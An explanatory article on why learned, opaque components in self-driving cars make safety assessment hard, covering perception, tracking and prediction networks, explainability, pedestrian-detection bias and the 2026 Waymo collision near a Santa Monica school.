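# Opaque learned components in self-driving cars and what they mean for judging safety

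## What a driving system does, and what makes part of it opaque

A self-driving car can steer, brake and accelerate without a person at the controls. Its driving system is all the software on its computers that uses data from cameras and other sensors to control the car. Engineers wrote some parts of this software line by line, and anyone with the code can read how those parts work. Other parts, called learned components, got their behaviour from training on large collections of data, and that behaviour is encoded in millions of numerical weights. These components are opaque because a person can read every weight and still be unable to tell why the car did or did not brake.

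That makes it harder to judge whether the car is safe enough for public roads. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a review of 84 publications, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) point out that ISO 26262, the established safety standard for vehicle electronics, was not written with such components in mind.

### From the sensors to the brake pedal

A car is travelling at 25 miles per hour, about 11 metres per second, along a street with a van parked at the kerb. A pedestrian steps out from behind the van, 20 metres ahead. Hard braking on a dry road, at roughly 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 9 metres, so the software has about one second to start braking. The public documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving system, makes it possible to trace what the software does in that time, stage by stage.

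Perception is the stage that works out what is around the car. In Autoware's *Perception component design*, it receives camera images, radar data, a map, the car's own position and a point cloud, which is the set of three-dimensional points that a lidar measures by timing reflected laser light. One of its outputs is a grid of the surroundings that marks blind spots, where the sensors return no information and "dynamic objects can jump out". The space behind the van is a blind spot, so perception can mark it before the pedestrian is visible.

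Once part of the pedestrian comes into view, a neural network called the detector turns the new sensor data into an object record. In Autoware, this record contains the probability that the object exists, its type with a confidence level, and its position, movement and shape. Perception also passes on the lidar points from anything the car must avoid, without a type or speed. A pedestrian the detector misses may still appear among these points as an obstacle.

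A record from a single moment doesn't show which way an object is moving. Tracking software links records of the same object from successive moments and estimates its velocity. The prediction stage then uses the object's track and the map to produce possible paths for the next few seconds, each with a probability. For instance, the pedestrian may keep walking into the lane or stop at the corner of the van.

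The planner then chooses the vehicle's path. According to Autoware's *Planning*, it receives the predicted objects, the cruder obstacle points, the grid with its blind spots and the state of the traffic lights. It outputs a trajectory, which is a series of points with a speed and an acceleration at each. Here the trajectory should stop short of the pedestrian. Autoware's default planner consists of rules that engineers wrote, and each of its modules reports a "planning factor", the reason it stops, slows or shifts the vehicle.

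Control makes the car follow the trajectory. Autoware's *Control component design* uses classical methods, meaning algorithms whose steps and quantities engineers wrote and can read. One computes the steering, and another computes the speed and acceleration. A gate limits abnormal commands, such as a sudden jerk of the wheel, and an adapter uses a table to look up how far to press the brake pedal for a given deceleration. An engineer can trace the pedal position back to the trajectory with arithmetic, but tracing the trajectory back to the camera image is much harder because it requires working back through the detector.

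On 23 January 2026 a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, faced a similar situation near a school in Santa Monica, California, and hit a nine-year-old girl, who reported minor injuries. Official accounts differ on where she came from. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, wrote in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), that she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, wrote in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that she ran from behind a double-parked SUV.

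The Waymo car was doing 17 mph where the limit was 25, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. Waymo said the car braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph according to the company's own model (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). That comparison puts the human "in this same situation", so it leaves open whether 17 mph was a sensible speed beside a line of cars at drop-off time. NHTSA opened an investigation into that question, asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", which concerns how the planner handled the blind spots before there was a child to detect.

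### With and without a supervising driver

When one of these stages goes wrong, the outcome depends on whether a person is also watching the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2 the software controls both steering and speed, while a driver supervises constantly and must be ready to take over "with or without warning" (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, *Levels of Automation*). Under SAE International's chart *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), that person is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals. At Level 3 the driver may attend to other things but must respond to a takeover request. At Level 4 the car drives itself within stated limits, such as a particular district, and nobody has to take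 over.

An assessor of a Level 2 system can count the driver as a second line of defence, but its value depends on how much time the driver has. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) cites an experiment by Huang and Pitts that compared takeover warnings of four and seven seconds. People given the shorter warning reacted faster but took over badly. In the case of the pedestrian at the van, the driver has one second to respond, and a detector that misses her gives no warning, which researchers call a silent failure. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of what helps drivers in such cases, notes that most displays of what the car is about to do are designed on the assumption that its perception is correct. A driver can catch slower errors, such as a drift towards an exit lane, but is a weak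 check when a pedestrian is at close range.

Level 4 systems lack even that check. SAE International treats crash avoidance as part of the automated system's job from Level 3 upwards. Waymo employs remote staff, but in Santa Monica the remote agent became involved only after the collision, calling the emergency services and giving directions for moving the car to the kerb. So at Level 4, any assurance that an assessor might have drawn from a Level 2 driver has to come from the system itself or from evidence about it.

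### A rule and a network

Suppose an engineer writes a rule that the car brakes if the gap to an object ahead is under 20 metres. Anyone can work out that the figure allows for 9 metres of braking plus one second of delay at 25 mph. A reader can also find where the rule fails without driving the car. At 40 mph, braking alone takes about 23 metres, so the car will hit the object. The reader can also see that the fix is to make the threshold grow with speed, and can then check the new line of code.

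A neural network can produce the same behaviour. It consists of many small calculating units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. For one input, the gap in metres, a unit computes

output = max(0, w × gap + b).

If the weight w is −1 and the constant b is 20, the output is above zero exactly when the gap is below 20 metres. Using that output to trigger the brake reproduces the earlier rule. Storing behaviour in weights does not by itself make it opaque, since anyone can still read the 20-metre threshold from the value of b.

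The trouble comes with size and with raw inputs. A two-megapixel colour image is six million numbers, and none of them is the gap. A network that takes in such images has millions of weights in many layers, and no engineer sets them. They start out random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, say an image on which a person has drawn a box round each pedestrian, and compares the output with the right answer. The loss is a single number for how wrong the output was. Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program moves all the weights slightly that way:

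w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η a small step size. It does this over and over, across a very large number of examples.

Between input and output, the network represents an object or a scene as an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) in a format fixed by training. Two pedestrians in different coats may get similar lists. But the individual numbers have no names and need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as height or distance. If the trained network brakes at around 20 metres, that threshold is spread over many weights that also affect other behaviour, so there is no line of code that an engineer could read or correct.

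Engineers accepted this because the readable rule needs the gap as an input, and the hard part is working out the gap from six million colour values. Learned methods do this better, which Kuznietsov and colleagues give as the reason these methods now dominate the field. Planning is a less clear-cut case. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* reports complaints that hand-written planners cope poorly with unforeseen scenes and with manoeuvres that drivers negotiate between them, such as merging. Autoware's users can now replace the rule-based planner with one trained on driving data. The controller still receives a trajectory in the same format, but there is no longer a written condition behind each stop.

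Some developers go further and train one network to map sensor data straight to a trajectory. The network may contain no traffic light detector or list of objects, so an engineer has no intermediate result to check. According to the Autoware documentation, it is hard to establish "what the network has learned". Atakishiyev and colleagues note that separate modules make an error easier to locate, but also pass their errors to later modules, where these accumulate. End-to-end training is meant to fix this by using the error in the final driving output to adjust every learned part, back to the sensor inputs. A system trained this way can still have separate parts with outputs that people can inspect. Companies with cars on the road combine the parts differently.

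### Opacity and faithful explanation

A component is opaque if someone can inspect its inputs, outputs and weights and still be unable to show why it gave a particular output. Opacity is different from secrecy, because a rule that a company keeps secret may be easy to read, while a network may remain opaque even after the company publishes every weight. Systems without neural networks can also be opaque. Kuznietsov and colleagues remark that a system made entirely of readable parts can be too large for anyone to trace.

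An explanation is an account, in terms a person can follow, of why the component did what it did. It is faithful if it names what actually produced the decision, but many explanations are only plausible, meaning that they fit the scene. Suppose the car stops at the van and its screen shows "stopping for pedestrian", while the network was responding to the brake lights of a car ahead that had also stopped for the pedestrian. The message is plausible and stopping was right, but the same network may not stop for a pedestrian on the next street if there is no car in front. Kuznietsov and colleagues would call the decision to stop justifiable, which means that someone can show why the output was right without showing how the system arrived at it. They also warn that the explanations a system supplies alongside its outputs may not reflect the real causal chain.

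An explanation can accurately describe one stage of a driving system without explaining another. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a test in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a small black sticker on a 35 mph sign. A Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 and accelerated. A message such as "the speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would have correctly explained the decision to speed up, and a passenger could have acted on it, but it would not have helped an engineer understand why the vision system mistook a 3 for an 8.

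The explainability gap is the difference between what an assessor needs to know about why a system acts as it does and what anyone can establish. The size of the gap depends on what the assessor is asking.

### Three missing answers, and who needs them

An assessor may want to know why the system made a particular decision. The public documents on the Santa Monica case give speeds and positions and show that the car braked, but not why it was travelling at 17 mph. As of its March 2026 account, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

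Explaining one of the system's decisions does not tell us when the system will fail. A complete account of one braking manoeuvre, for example, would not reveal which pedestrians the detector tends to miss. Conversely, testers can find a pattern of failure without understanding its cause. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite work by Li and others that found pedestrian detectors more likely to miss children and people with darker skin. This could be found without examining the inside of a network, but someone had to think of sorting the results by age and skin tone. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) argues that a lack of explainability limits safety validation, and one way it does so is that failures no one has thought to test for stay hidden.

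It is also harder to confirm that a fix has removed the cause of a failure when the component is a network. With the 20-metre rule, an engineer edits the line and checks it. The usual repair for a network is further training on examples of the failure, which changes weights throughout the network. Atakishiyev and colleagues list among the known hazards of machine learning that separate training runs on the same data can give different results. If the retrained network passes the old test, the engineer still doesn't know whether the cause is gone. In Austin, Texas, Waymo's cars were still illegally passing school buses after the company said it had updated the software, according to a local news report cited in The Independent's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school*.

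People need these answers at very different speeds. A safety driver, who sits at the wheel of a test car to step in when it errs, has a few seconds at most and can do little with a reason. A sign that the system is about to fail is more useful, such as a display that shows nothing where the driver can see a pedestrian. Passengers have more time but less to do, so an explanation mostly helps them match their trust to what the car can do. If it is merely plausible, it may lead them to trust the car too much. Engineers work over days or weeks and need all three answers, especially the one about the fix, because they make it.

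Crash investigators need to know why a car made a particular decision, often when there is nobody to ask. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the Molly problem, a thought experiment in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl named Molly and no one sees it happen. In a survey of 296 people, 97% expected the car's software to be aware of the collision and 94% thought the car should have stopped at the scene. Atakishiyev and colleagues propose that the car keep a log that pairs each action with an explanation. Such a log would help only to the extent that its explanations gave the actual reasons for the car's actions. Otherwise, the explanations could be plausible but wrong, and video might be more useful to investigators. In the Santa Monica case, the NTSB could reconstruct the girl's path using video from a school camera and the car.

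Regulators have to decide about a whole fleet. NHTSA's file on the Santa Monica crash covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, and the agency expects to examine how the system is meant to behave around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, including how it handles speed limits. Explaining why one car braked as it did on 24th Street is a small part of that. The agency also needs to know where else the same software would drive past a row of stopped cars at 17 mph, and whether an update would change that behavior.

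## Perception: how networks find objects in camera and lidar data

Developers adopted learned components for perception before any other stage of driving, because nobody has written readable rules that reliably find a pedestrian behind a van in camera images.

### Why rules for pixels fail

Each pixel in a colour image is three numbers, for red, green and blue. A hand-written rule for detecting pedestrians would have to specify which arrangements of these numbers show a person. A rule that looks for tall dark shapes on a lighter background would miss people in white coats and mistake lamp posts for pedestrians. Adding an exception for white coats would make the rule mistake white doors for people too. When a pedestrian takes a single step, most of the pixels along her outline change, although the car still needs to avoid her.

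A good detector has to disregard large differences between images of the same kind of object and respond to small differences between images of different kinds. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) illustrate this in a review of deep learning with the Samoyed, a white wolf-like breed of dog. Two photographs of Samoyeds can differ greatly if the poses and surroundings differ, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds can be nearly identical pixel for pixel.

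Engineers used to deal with this by writing feature extractors, programs that convert pixels into more useful quantities, such as how many edges run in each direction in each part of the image. They then trained a simple classifier on these quantities. The classifier was learned, but a person had chosen what to measure. In 2012 a neural network almost halved the error rate in a contest to recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) recounts that computer vision researchers then quickly abandoned their hand-engineered methods. Waymo's *Google I/O Recap* (2018) reports that deep networks cut the company's error rate in detecting pedestrians by a factor of 100 within months, though it doesn't give the rates.

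Perception also suits training because people can supply the right answers. Almost anyone can draw a box round a pedestrian, even if they can't explain how they recognised her, and training doesn't require the explanation.

### A convolution by hand

The network that won in 2012 was a convolutional network. Its basic operation, the convolution, multiplies a small grid of weights, called a filter, by a patch of the image and adds up the results. Here are a 3×3 filter and two patches of brightness values:

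```
   filter          edge patch      uniform patch
 −1   0   1        0   0   9         9   9   9
 −1   0   1        0   0   9         9   9   9
 −1   0   1        0   0   9         9   9   9
```

On the edge patch, each row gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 9) = 9, so the three rows add to 27. On the uniform patch, each row gives −9 + 0 + 9 = 0, so the total is 0. The filter therefore gives a high value where a dark area meets a bright one to its right, and 0 where the brightness is even. An edge from bright to dark gives −27, which the max(0, …) step turns into 0, so the network needs another filter to detect that kind of edge.

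The software applies the same nine weights at every position in the image and stores the results in a new grid called a feature map. The filter therefore responds to an edge the same way wherever it appears, and the network doesn't have to learn to recognize pedestrians separately in each part of the image.

The next layer applies its own filters to the feature maps. One filter might give a high value where a vertical edge meets a horizontal one. Between some layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the result depend less on exact position. According to LeCun and colleagues, the first layer typically detects edges, the second arrangements of edges, the third parts of familiar objects, and later layers whole objects. The last layer gives a score for each class, such as pedestrian or car.

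Training tends to produce this sequence, though nobody specified it. The filter above is readable because its weights were easy to choose by hand, but training sets the filters in a real network. The loss compares only the final boxes and scores with the labels, so a unit in the tenth layer doesn't have to stand for a leg. It may give high values for legs, fence posts and folded umbrellas. An engineer can often recognise an edge filter in the first layer, but units in the middle layers may not match any human concept.

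### From six cameras and a lidar to one map

A camera records colour and detail but not distance, and a lidar measures distance but returns only scattered points. Waymo also uses radar to measure speed and to detect objects through heavy rain, fog or dust, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. Combining these sources takes several steps, which *BEVFusion*, an open design by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), shows clearly. They tested it on nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded with six cameras and a lidar.

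The software first extracts features from the images. It shrinks each image to 256 by 704 pixels, and a network converts the smaller image into a grid of 32 by 88 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers describing that part of the image.

The lidar data need a grid too, because convolutions work on regular cells and the points lie wherever the laser hit something. BEVFusion sorts the points into small three-dimensional boxes. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) uses a simpler method, dividing the ground into squares 16 centimetres wide and treating all the points above one square as a pillar. Nine numbers describe each point, including its position, how strongly it reflected the laser and how far it lies from the middle of its pillar. A small learned layer turns these into 64 features, and the pillar keeps the largest value of each feature among its points. The result is like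 an image seen from above. About 97% of it is empty, and ordinary convolutions run on it quickly. Lang and colleagues used a learned layer partly because the formulas engineers had previously written by hand for each cell could need a lot of rework for each new arrangement of sensors.

The camera and lidar features then need a shared coordinate system. Projecting the lidar points onto the camera image can place points side by side that are many metres apart in depth. Attaching camera features to lidar points discards most of the camera features, since fewer than 5% coincide with a point from a 32-beam lidar. Liu and colleagues therefore convert both to a bird's-eye view, a grid laid over the ground around the car.

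For the lidar, this only means flattening the data. Camera data is harder to handle, because a pixel gives the direction of an object but not its distance. The network therefore estimates a probability for each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres. Suppose one feature has the value 10, and the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to 20 metres and 0.3 to 25 metres. The software puts 7 at the nearer point and 3 at the farther one, then adds up the values that fall in the same ground square. If the probabilities are wrong, the pedestrian's features end up in the wrong place.

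The software then stacks the two grids so that every ground square holds both camera and lidar features. More convolutional layers combine these features and compensate for small misalignments caused by poor distance estimates. For each class, the network produces a map of scores that peaks at the likely centres of objects, and estimates each object's size, heading and velocity. The record for the pedestrian might give a confidence of 0.82 and a position 19.6 metres ahead. An assessor can compare that record with the street, but cannot do the same with the combined grid it was computed from, because the grid is an embedding.

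### Where transformers and classical methods fit

Some detectors now use transformers, which are networks built on attention, as well as convolutions. Attention computes how well each part of an image matches other parts, turns the matches into proportions that add up to 1, and mixes the parts' features in those proportions. A pedestrian's head above a car's bonnet and feet below its bumper can affect each other's features in one step, even with many pixels between them. Bengio and colleagues describe detectors with a transformer on top of a convolutional network. BEVFusion uses a transformer for the image features and convolutions for the lidar and the combined grid, and some other designs use attention to move camera features into the top-down view. Attention makes a network harder to interpret because the proportions change with every image, so the stored weights alone don't show which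 parts of a scene will influence each other.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "sensor fusion encoder" that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces both objects and embeddings. Waymo also says that the industry began with separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights, and that fewer, larger models work better. It argues that the data should determine what is relevant, instead of "brittle human priors", meaning choices that people wrote down.

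Some classical methods remain, mostly where geometry gives an exact answer. Calibration measures each camera's lens and mounting position, and a formula uses these measurements to find the ground square for every combination of image cell and distance. The results don't change unless the camera shifts on the car, so Liu and colleagues compute them in advance. Together with a faster way of adding up the features, this cut the time needed to convert camera features from over 500 milliseconds to 12. At 25 mph, a car travels more than five metres in the time saved. An engineer can check the formula with a tape measure, but not the learned distance estimates that feed into it.

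Another classical method is lidar clustering. The software removes the ground and other background, then groups the remaining points that lie close together. It needs no training examples, so it can report an obstacle of a kind no one has labelled, like the untyped obstacle points that Autoware passes to its planner. But a rule that joins points less than 30 centimetres apart may merge a pedestrian with a van right beside her, and it can't distinguish a child from a bin.

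### Setting the confidence threshold

A detector produces many candidate boxes, most with low confidence. Engineers choose a threshold, and the software discards every box below it. Suppose a short recording contains five pedestrians, and the detector gives them confidence scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.15. It also gives 0.55 to a poster of a person, 0.30 to a post, 0.20 to a bush and 0.10 to a shadow.

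| Threshold | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 3 |

No threshold gets everything right, because the poster scores higher than two of the people. Missing a pedestrian is worse than a false alarm, but a car that brakes hard for bushes may be hit from behind. A person chooses the threshold, which is a single readable number, but the network produces the scores it is applied to.

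The same threshold can also affect detectors very differently. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the share of pedestrians missed from 5.6% to 10.8% for Cascade R-CNN and from 19.8% to 62.0% for YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector.

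In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) measured how many "ghost detections", or boxes unrelated to any pedestrian, detectors produce when set to miss as few nearby pedestrians as possible. They trained 44 detectors, 11 from each of four designs, and focused on 348 clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, a cautious stopping distance at 30 km/h. For each detector, they found the highest threshold that kept missed pedestrians to the minimum it could achieve. Even the best result had 0.48 ghost detections per image. Seven detectors still missed at least one pedestrian with the threshold at 0.01. The right threshold also varied greatly between detectors of the same design trained on the same images, so engineers would have to reset it after each retraining. The tests used single images, whereas a car that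 tracks objects over time can discard some ghosts that appear only once.

### Weather, stickers and unfamiliar objects

Poor visibility, a factor in Tesla crashes that NHTSA has investigated, affects cameras and lidar differently. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), Kumar, Brophy and colleagues tested the published BEVFusion network without retraining it. They blurred parts of the camera images to imitate a fogged or dirty lens, and randomly deleted lidar points to imitate fog and rain. They mainly measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct.

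| Sensors used | Undisturbed | Camera blurred | Lidar points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6 | 20.9 | – |
| Lidar only | 64.7 | – | 34.1 |
| Both | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

When the network used both sensors, its score fell little with bad camera images and a lot with bad lidar data. It had learned to depend mainly on lidar during training, without an engineer specifying this. Kumar and colleagues measured the dependence from the outside by damaging one input at a time. Real fog tends to remove distant lidar points first rather than deleting points evenly, so these scores are better evidence of the network's reliance on each sensor than of how it would perform on a foggy road. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, added a small network that repairs the combined grid before the final layers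 use it. This improved the score by 4.4 points in low light, but by only 1.2 when camera images were missing.

People can also deliberately alter what a camera records, as the McAfee researchers did with their sticker on the speed limit sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four production car models with stickers designed to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from research networks. Of 30 combinations of sign, sticker design and car, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. The papers that introduced the stickers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%.

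A likely reason for the gap is memory outside the network. Once these cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they have passed it, so a sticker meant to hide the sign has to work in every frame. If it works with a probability of 90% in each of 20 independent frames, it hides the sign throughout only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. But the same memory makes a fake sign more dangerous, because the network only has to accept it once. If the network accepts the fake in 10% of frames, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 is 88%. Testing the network alone would therefore overestimate the risk from stickers that hide signs and underestimate the risk from fake signs.

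Ordinary clothing can cause failures too. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing a road at night. Across all clothing and lighting conditions, the Subaru Forester hit the dummy in 2% of trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. When the dummy wore reflective strips, which are meant to make people easier to see, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow down at all. These systems assist a human driver and are much simpler than a robotaxi's. Even so, Kidd and Spivey could only suggest that the sensors might be inadequate or the detection software too brittle, faults that would need different repairs.

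Most detectors also work from a fixed list of classes. According to *Detecting What Matters* (2025), they may miss an object that isn't on the list or give it a listed label with high confidence. Adjusting the confidence threshold doesn't remove a confident mistake or recover an object that has no box. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) proposes a monitor for such silent failures. It compares the detector's internal features with an embedding of the same image from a second, general-purpose vision network, and warns that the detector may have missed a person when the angle between the two is large. The warning applies to the whole image and includes no explanation, and the monitor is itself a learned component.

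### Why average accuracy doesn't say who will be missed

A detector that misses 10% of pedestrians overall may miss some groups much more often than others. For example, if one pedestrian in five is a child, it could be missing 2% of adults and 42% of children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li and others, 2023) found that eight detectors missed children more often than adults, by an average of 20 percentage points. Children take up fewer pixels, which probably explains part of the gap.

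Detection also depends on a person's posture and on which parts of the body are hidden. In the European images, with a threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed people 6.8 percentage points more often when their legs were together, and missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. Someone crossing the road in front of a car is usually side-on to it. The miss rate rose by 21 points on average when an ankle, knee or hip was out of view, compared with 5 points for an eye, ear or nose. Khoshkdahan and colleagues give a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle as a typical case of a hidden lower body, which is also the situation at the van.

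Benchmarks can rank detectors in the wrong order for safety. Feifel and colleagues found that distant pedestrians dominate the usual test set for pedestrian detection. The designs that ranked second and last on the standard score swapped places when the researchers counted only nearby pedestrians and ghost detections. The standard score also averages over several thresholds, while a car uses only the one its engineers chose.

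A typical score also doesn't reflect the consequences of a miss. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene where a detector found five of nine objects and produced no false boxes, so its precision was 100%. The proposed safety score for the scene is 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist the car could have hit.

The same problem appears in crash records. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads, and that most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. An assessor can ask for separate figures for darkness, children or pedestrians whose legs are hidden, but these give the odds for a group. The network's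 score for one person also depends on details such as their coat, the colour of a nearby van and the light at that moment, and that combination may not be in any test set. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an output, can only be drawn once there is an image to examine.

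## Tracking and prediction: filters, recurrent networks and transformers

A car needs a memory of earlier detections to work out an object's speed and to keep track of things it can no longer see. If a passing cyclist hides the pedestrian at the van for half a second, she vanishes from the detector's output while she is still in the road. One driverless car moved off after losing sight of a police officer. Intentions also show only over time. A driver who slows and drifts towards the centre line is probably about to turn left, though either movement alone could mean something else.

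A driving system has to carry information from one moment to the next. Older designs store it as a short list of labelled quantities, while newer ones store much of it as an embedding.

### A memory with labels

A Kalman filter is a classical method that estimates a few quantities for each tracked object, usually its position and velocity. It also keeps a variance for each estimate, which measures its uncertainty. At every time step, the filter predicts the object's current position using a motion rule such as "old position plus velocity times elapsed time", then corrects the prediction with the new measurement.

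Suppose the filter predicts that a cyclist is 10.0 metres ahead, with a variance of 4, which means a typical error of 2 metres. The detector puts her at 12.0 metres, with a variance of 1. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement, and a number called the gain sets how far:

gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 10.0 + 0.8 × (12.0 − 10.0) = 11.6 metres

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

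The estimate is closer to the measurement than to the prediction because the measurement was more certain. The filter also corrects the velocity in the same step, using the covariance, which describes how errors in position and velocity vary together. If the covariance is 2, the gain for velocity is 2 / (4 + 1) = 0.4, so the 2-metre gap between the predicted and measured positions raises the cyclist's estimated speed by 0.8 metres per second, although no sensor measured her speed.

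When a van hides the cyclist, the filter has no new measurements to correct its predictions. If each step adds 0.5 to the variance, five hidden steps raise it from 0.8 to 3.3. The filter still gives a position for her, and the variance shows how uncertain that position is. An engineer can trace any of these figures by redoing the arithmetic.

However, the filter's accuracy depends on its motion rule. If the rule assumes constant velocity, the filter will predict that a pedestrian is still moving into the lane for a few time steps after she has stopped at the kerb. The tracker also has to decide which new detection belongs to which existing track. If it starts a new track by mistake, it loses the velocity it had estimated. Uber's test car repeatedly lost a pedestrian's history in this way before it killed her in 2018.

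### Recurrent networks and the hidden state

A rule that assumes constant velocity often works for about a second, but it does badly over eight. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, tested one on recordings from Waymo's cars. Its eight-second forecasts for other vehicles were off by 11.0 metres on average, against 1.34 metres for a recurrent network. This comparison makes the network look better than it should, because the researchers preferentially chose road users that did not hold a steady course, and they scored the best of the network's six guesses against the rule's single one. Engineers turned to training because nobody has written a readable rule that reliably predicts when a driver will change lanes.

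A recurrent network replaces the filter's labelled quantities with a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. At each step it combines the previous hidden state with the new input x:

h_t = f(W h_{t−1} + U x_t)

W and U are weights set by training, and f is a function that keeps the results within a fixed range. Another layer turns the hidden state into a forecast.

In this simple form, old information fades quickly. If a network with one unit has W = 0.5, an indicator light that it registered ten steps ago now contributes at most 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of its original effect. At ten steps a second, the signal is gone after one second. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a separate memory c and three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step:

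c_t = (forget gate) × c_{t−1} + (input gate) × (new content)

h_t = (output gate) × tanh(c_t)

With the forget gate at 0.98, about 82% of the memory of the indicator remains after ten steps. When the turn is over, the gate can drop towards 0 and clear that memory. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) credits the forget gate to Gers and colleagues.

Altché and de La Fortelle (2018), in *An LSTM Network for Highway Trajectory Prediction*, used 256 LSTM cells to forecast the trajectories of vehicles on US Highway 101 up to ten seconds ahead. They chose the inputs themselves, including the target vehicle's position and speed, and the gap, relative speed and time to collision for nine vehicles around it. They included the vehicle two places ahead because, in a traffic jam, its acceleration suggests that the stopped car behind it will soon move too. Unlike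 the inputs and outputs, the 256 numbers in the hidden state are not named quantities.

Training doesn't label what each number in a network's state represents. Suppose a network uses a car's distance, 20 metres, and its relative speed, −2 metres per second, to predict the distance one second later. It could store 20 and −2 and add them, or it could store their sum, 18, and their difference, 22, and output the first number. Both versions predict 18 metres, so they have the same loss, and training favours neither. A state with 256 numbers allows far more mixtures of this kind.

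Some hidden units are interpretable. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) found cells in text-trained networks that tracked line length, quotation marks and brackets. More generally, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, found some interpretable patterns among "significant noise". If one of a network's 256 cells tracked lane changes, that would help an assessor, but the other 255 would still affect the forecast.

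Developers can also design a predictor to produce an intermediate output that people can read. In *Intention-aware Long Horizon Trajectory Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles using Dual LSTM Networks*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained one LSTM to recognise the driver's intention and a second to predict the path from it. An assessor could compare the recognised intention with what the driver did next, to see whether a wrong prediction came from the intention or the path. The reason the first network misread an intention would still be somewhere in its hidden state.

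### How far attention has replaced recurrence

A recurrent network has to compress the past into one hidden state before later events show which parts of it matter. A transformer keeps a separate record of each past moment and uses attention to weigh these records against each other. If a cyclist put out an arm three seconds ago and has since had both hands on the handlebars, the transformer can give that one moment a weight of 0.6 and divide the rest among the others. *Mind the Noise* (2026) links transformers' higher accuracy to this direct access to the past, and *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) reports that most of the leading predictors are now transformers.

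Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) trained transformers on 447,000 hours of driving in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. The networks used five seconds of history to forecast the motion of eight road users at once over the next eleven seconds. The forecasts kept improving as the researchers used more computing power for training.

Transformers are also used for tracking. *STT* (Jing, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares a Kalman filter with a transformer given the same detections. It scores both on a standard tracking measure, with a maximum of 100, and on a stricter version that accepts a match only if the estimated speed and acceleration are also close to the true values. For a pedestrian, the estimated speed must be within 0.5 metres per second of the true speed.

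| | Kalman filter | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, standard score | 56.5 | 58.2 |
| Vehicles, stricter score | 34.6 | 48.0 |
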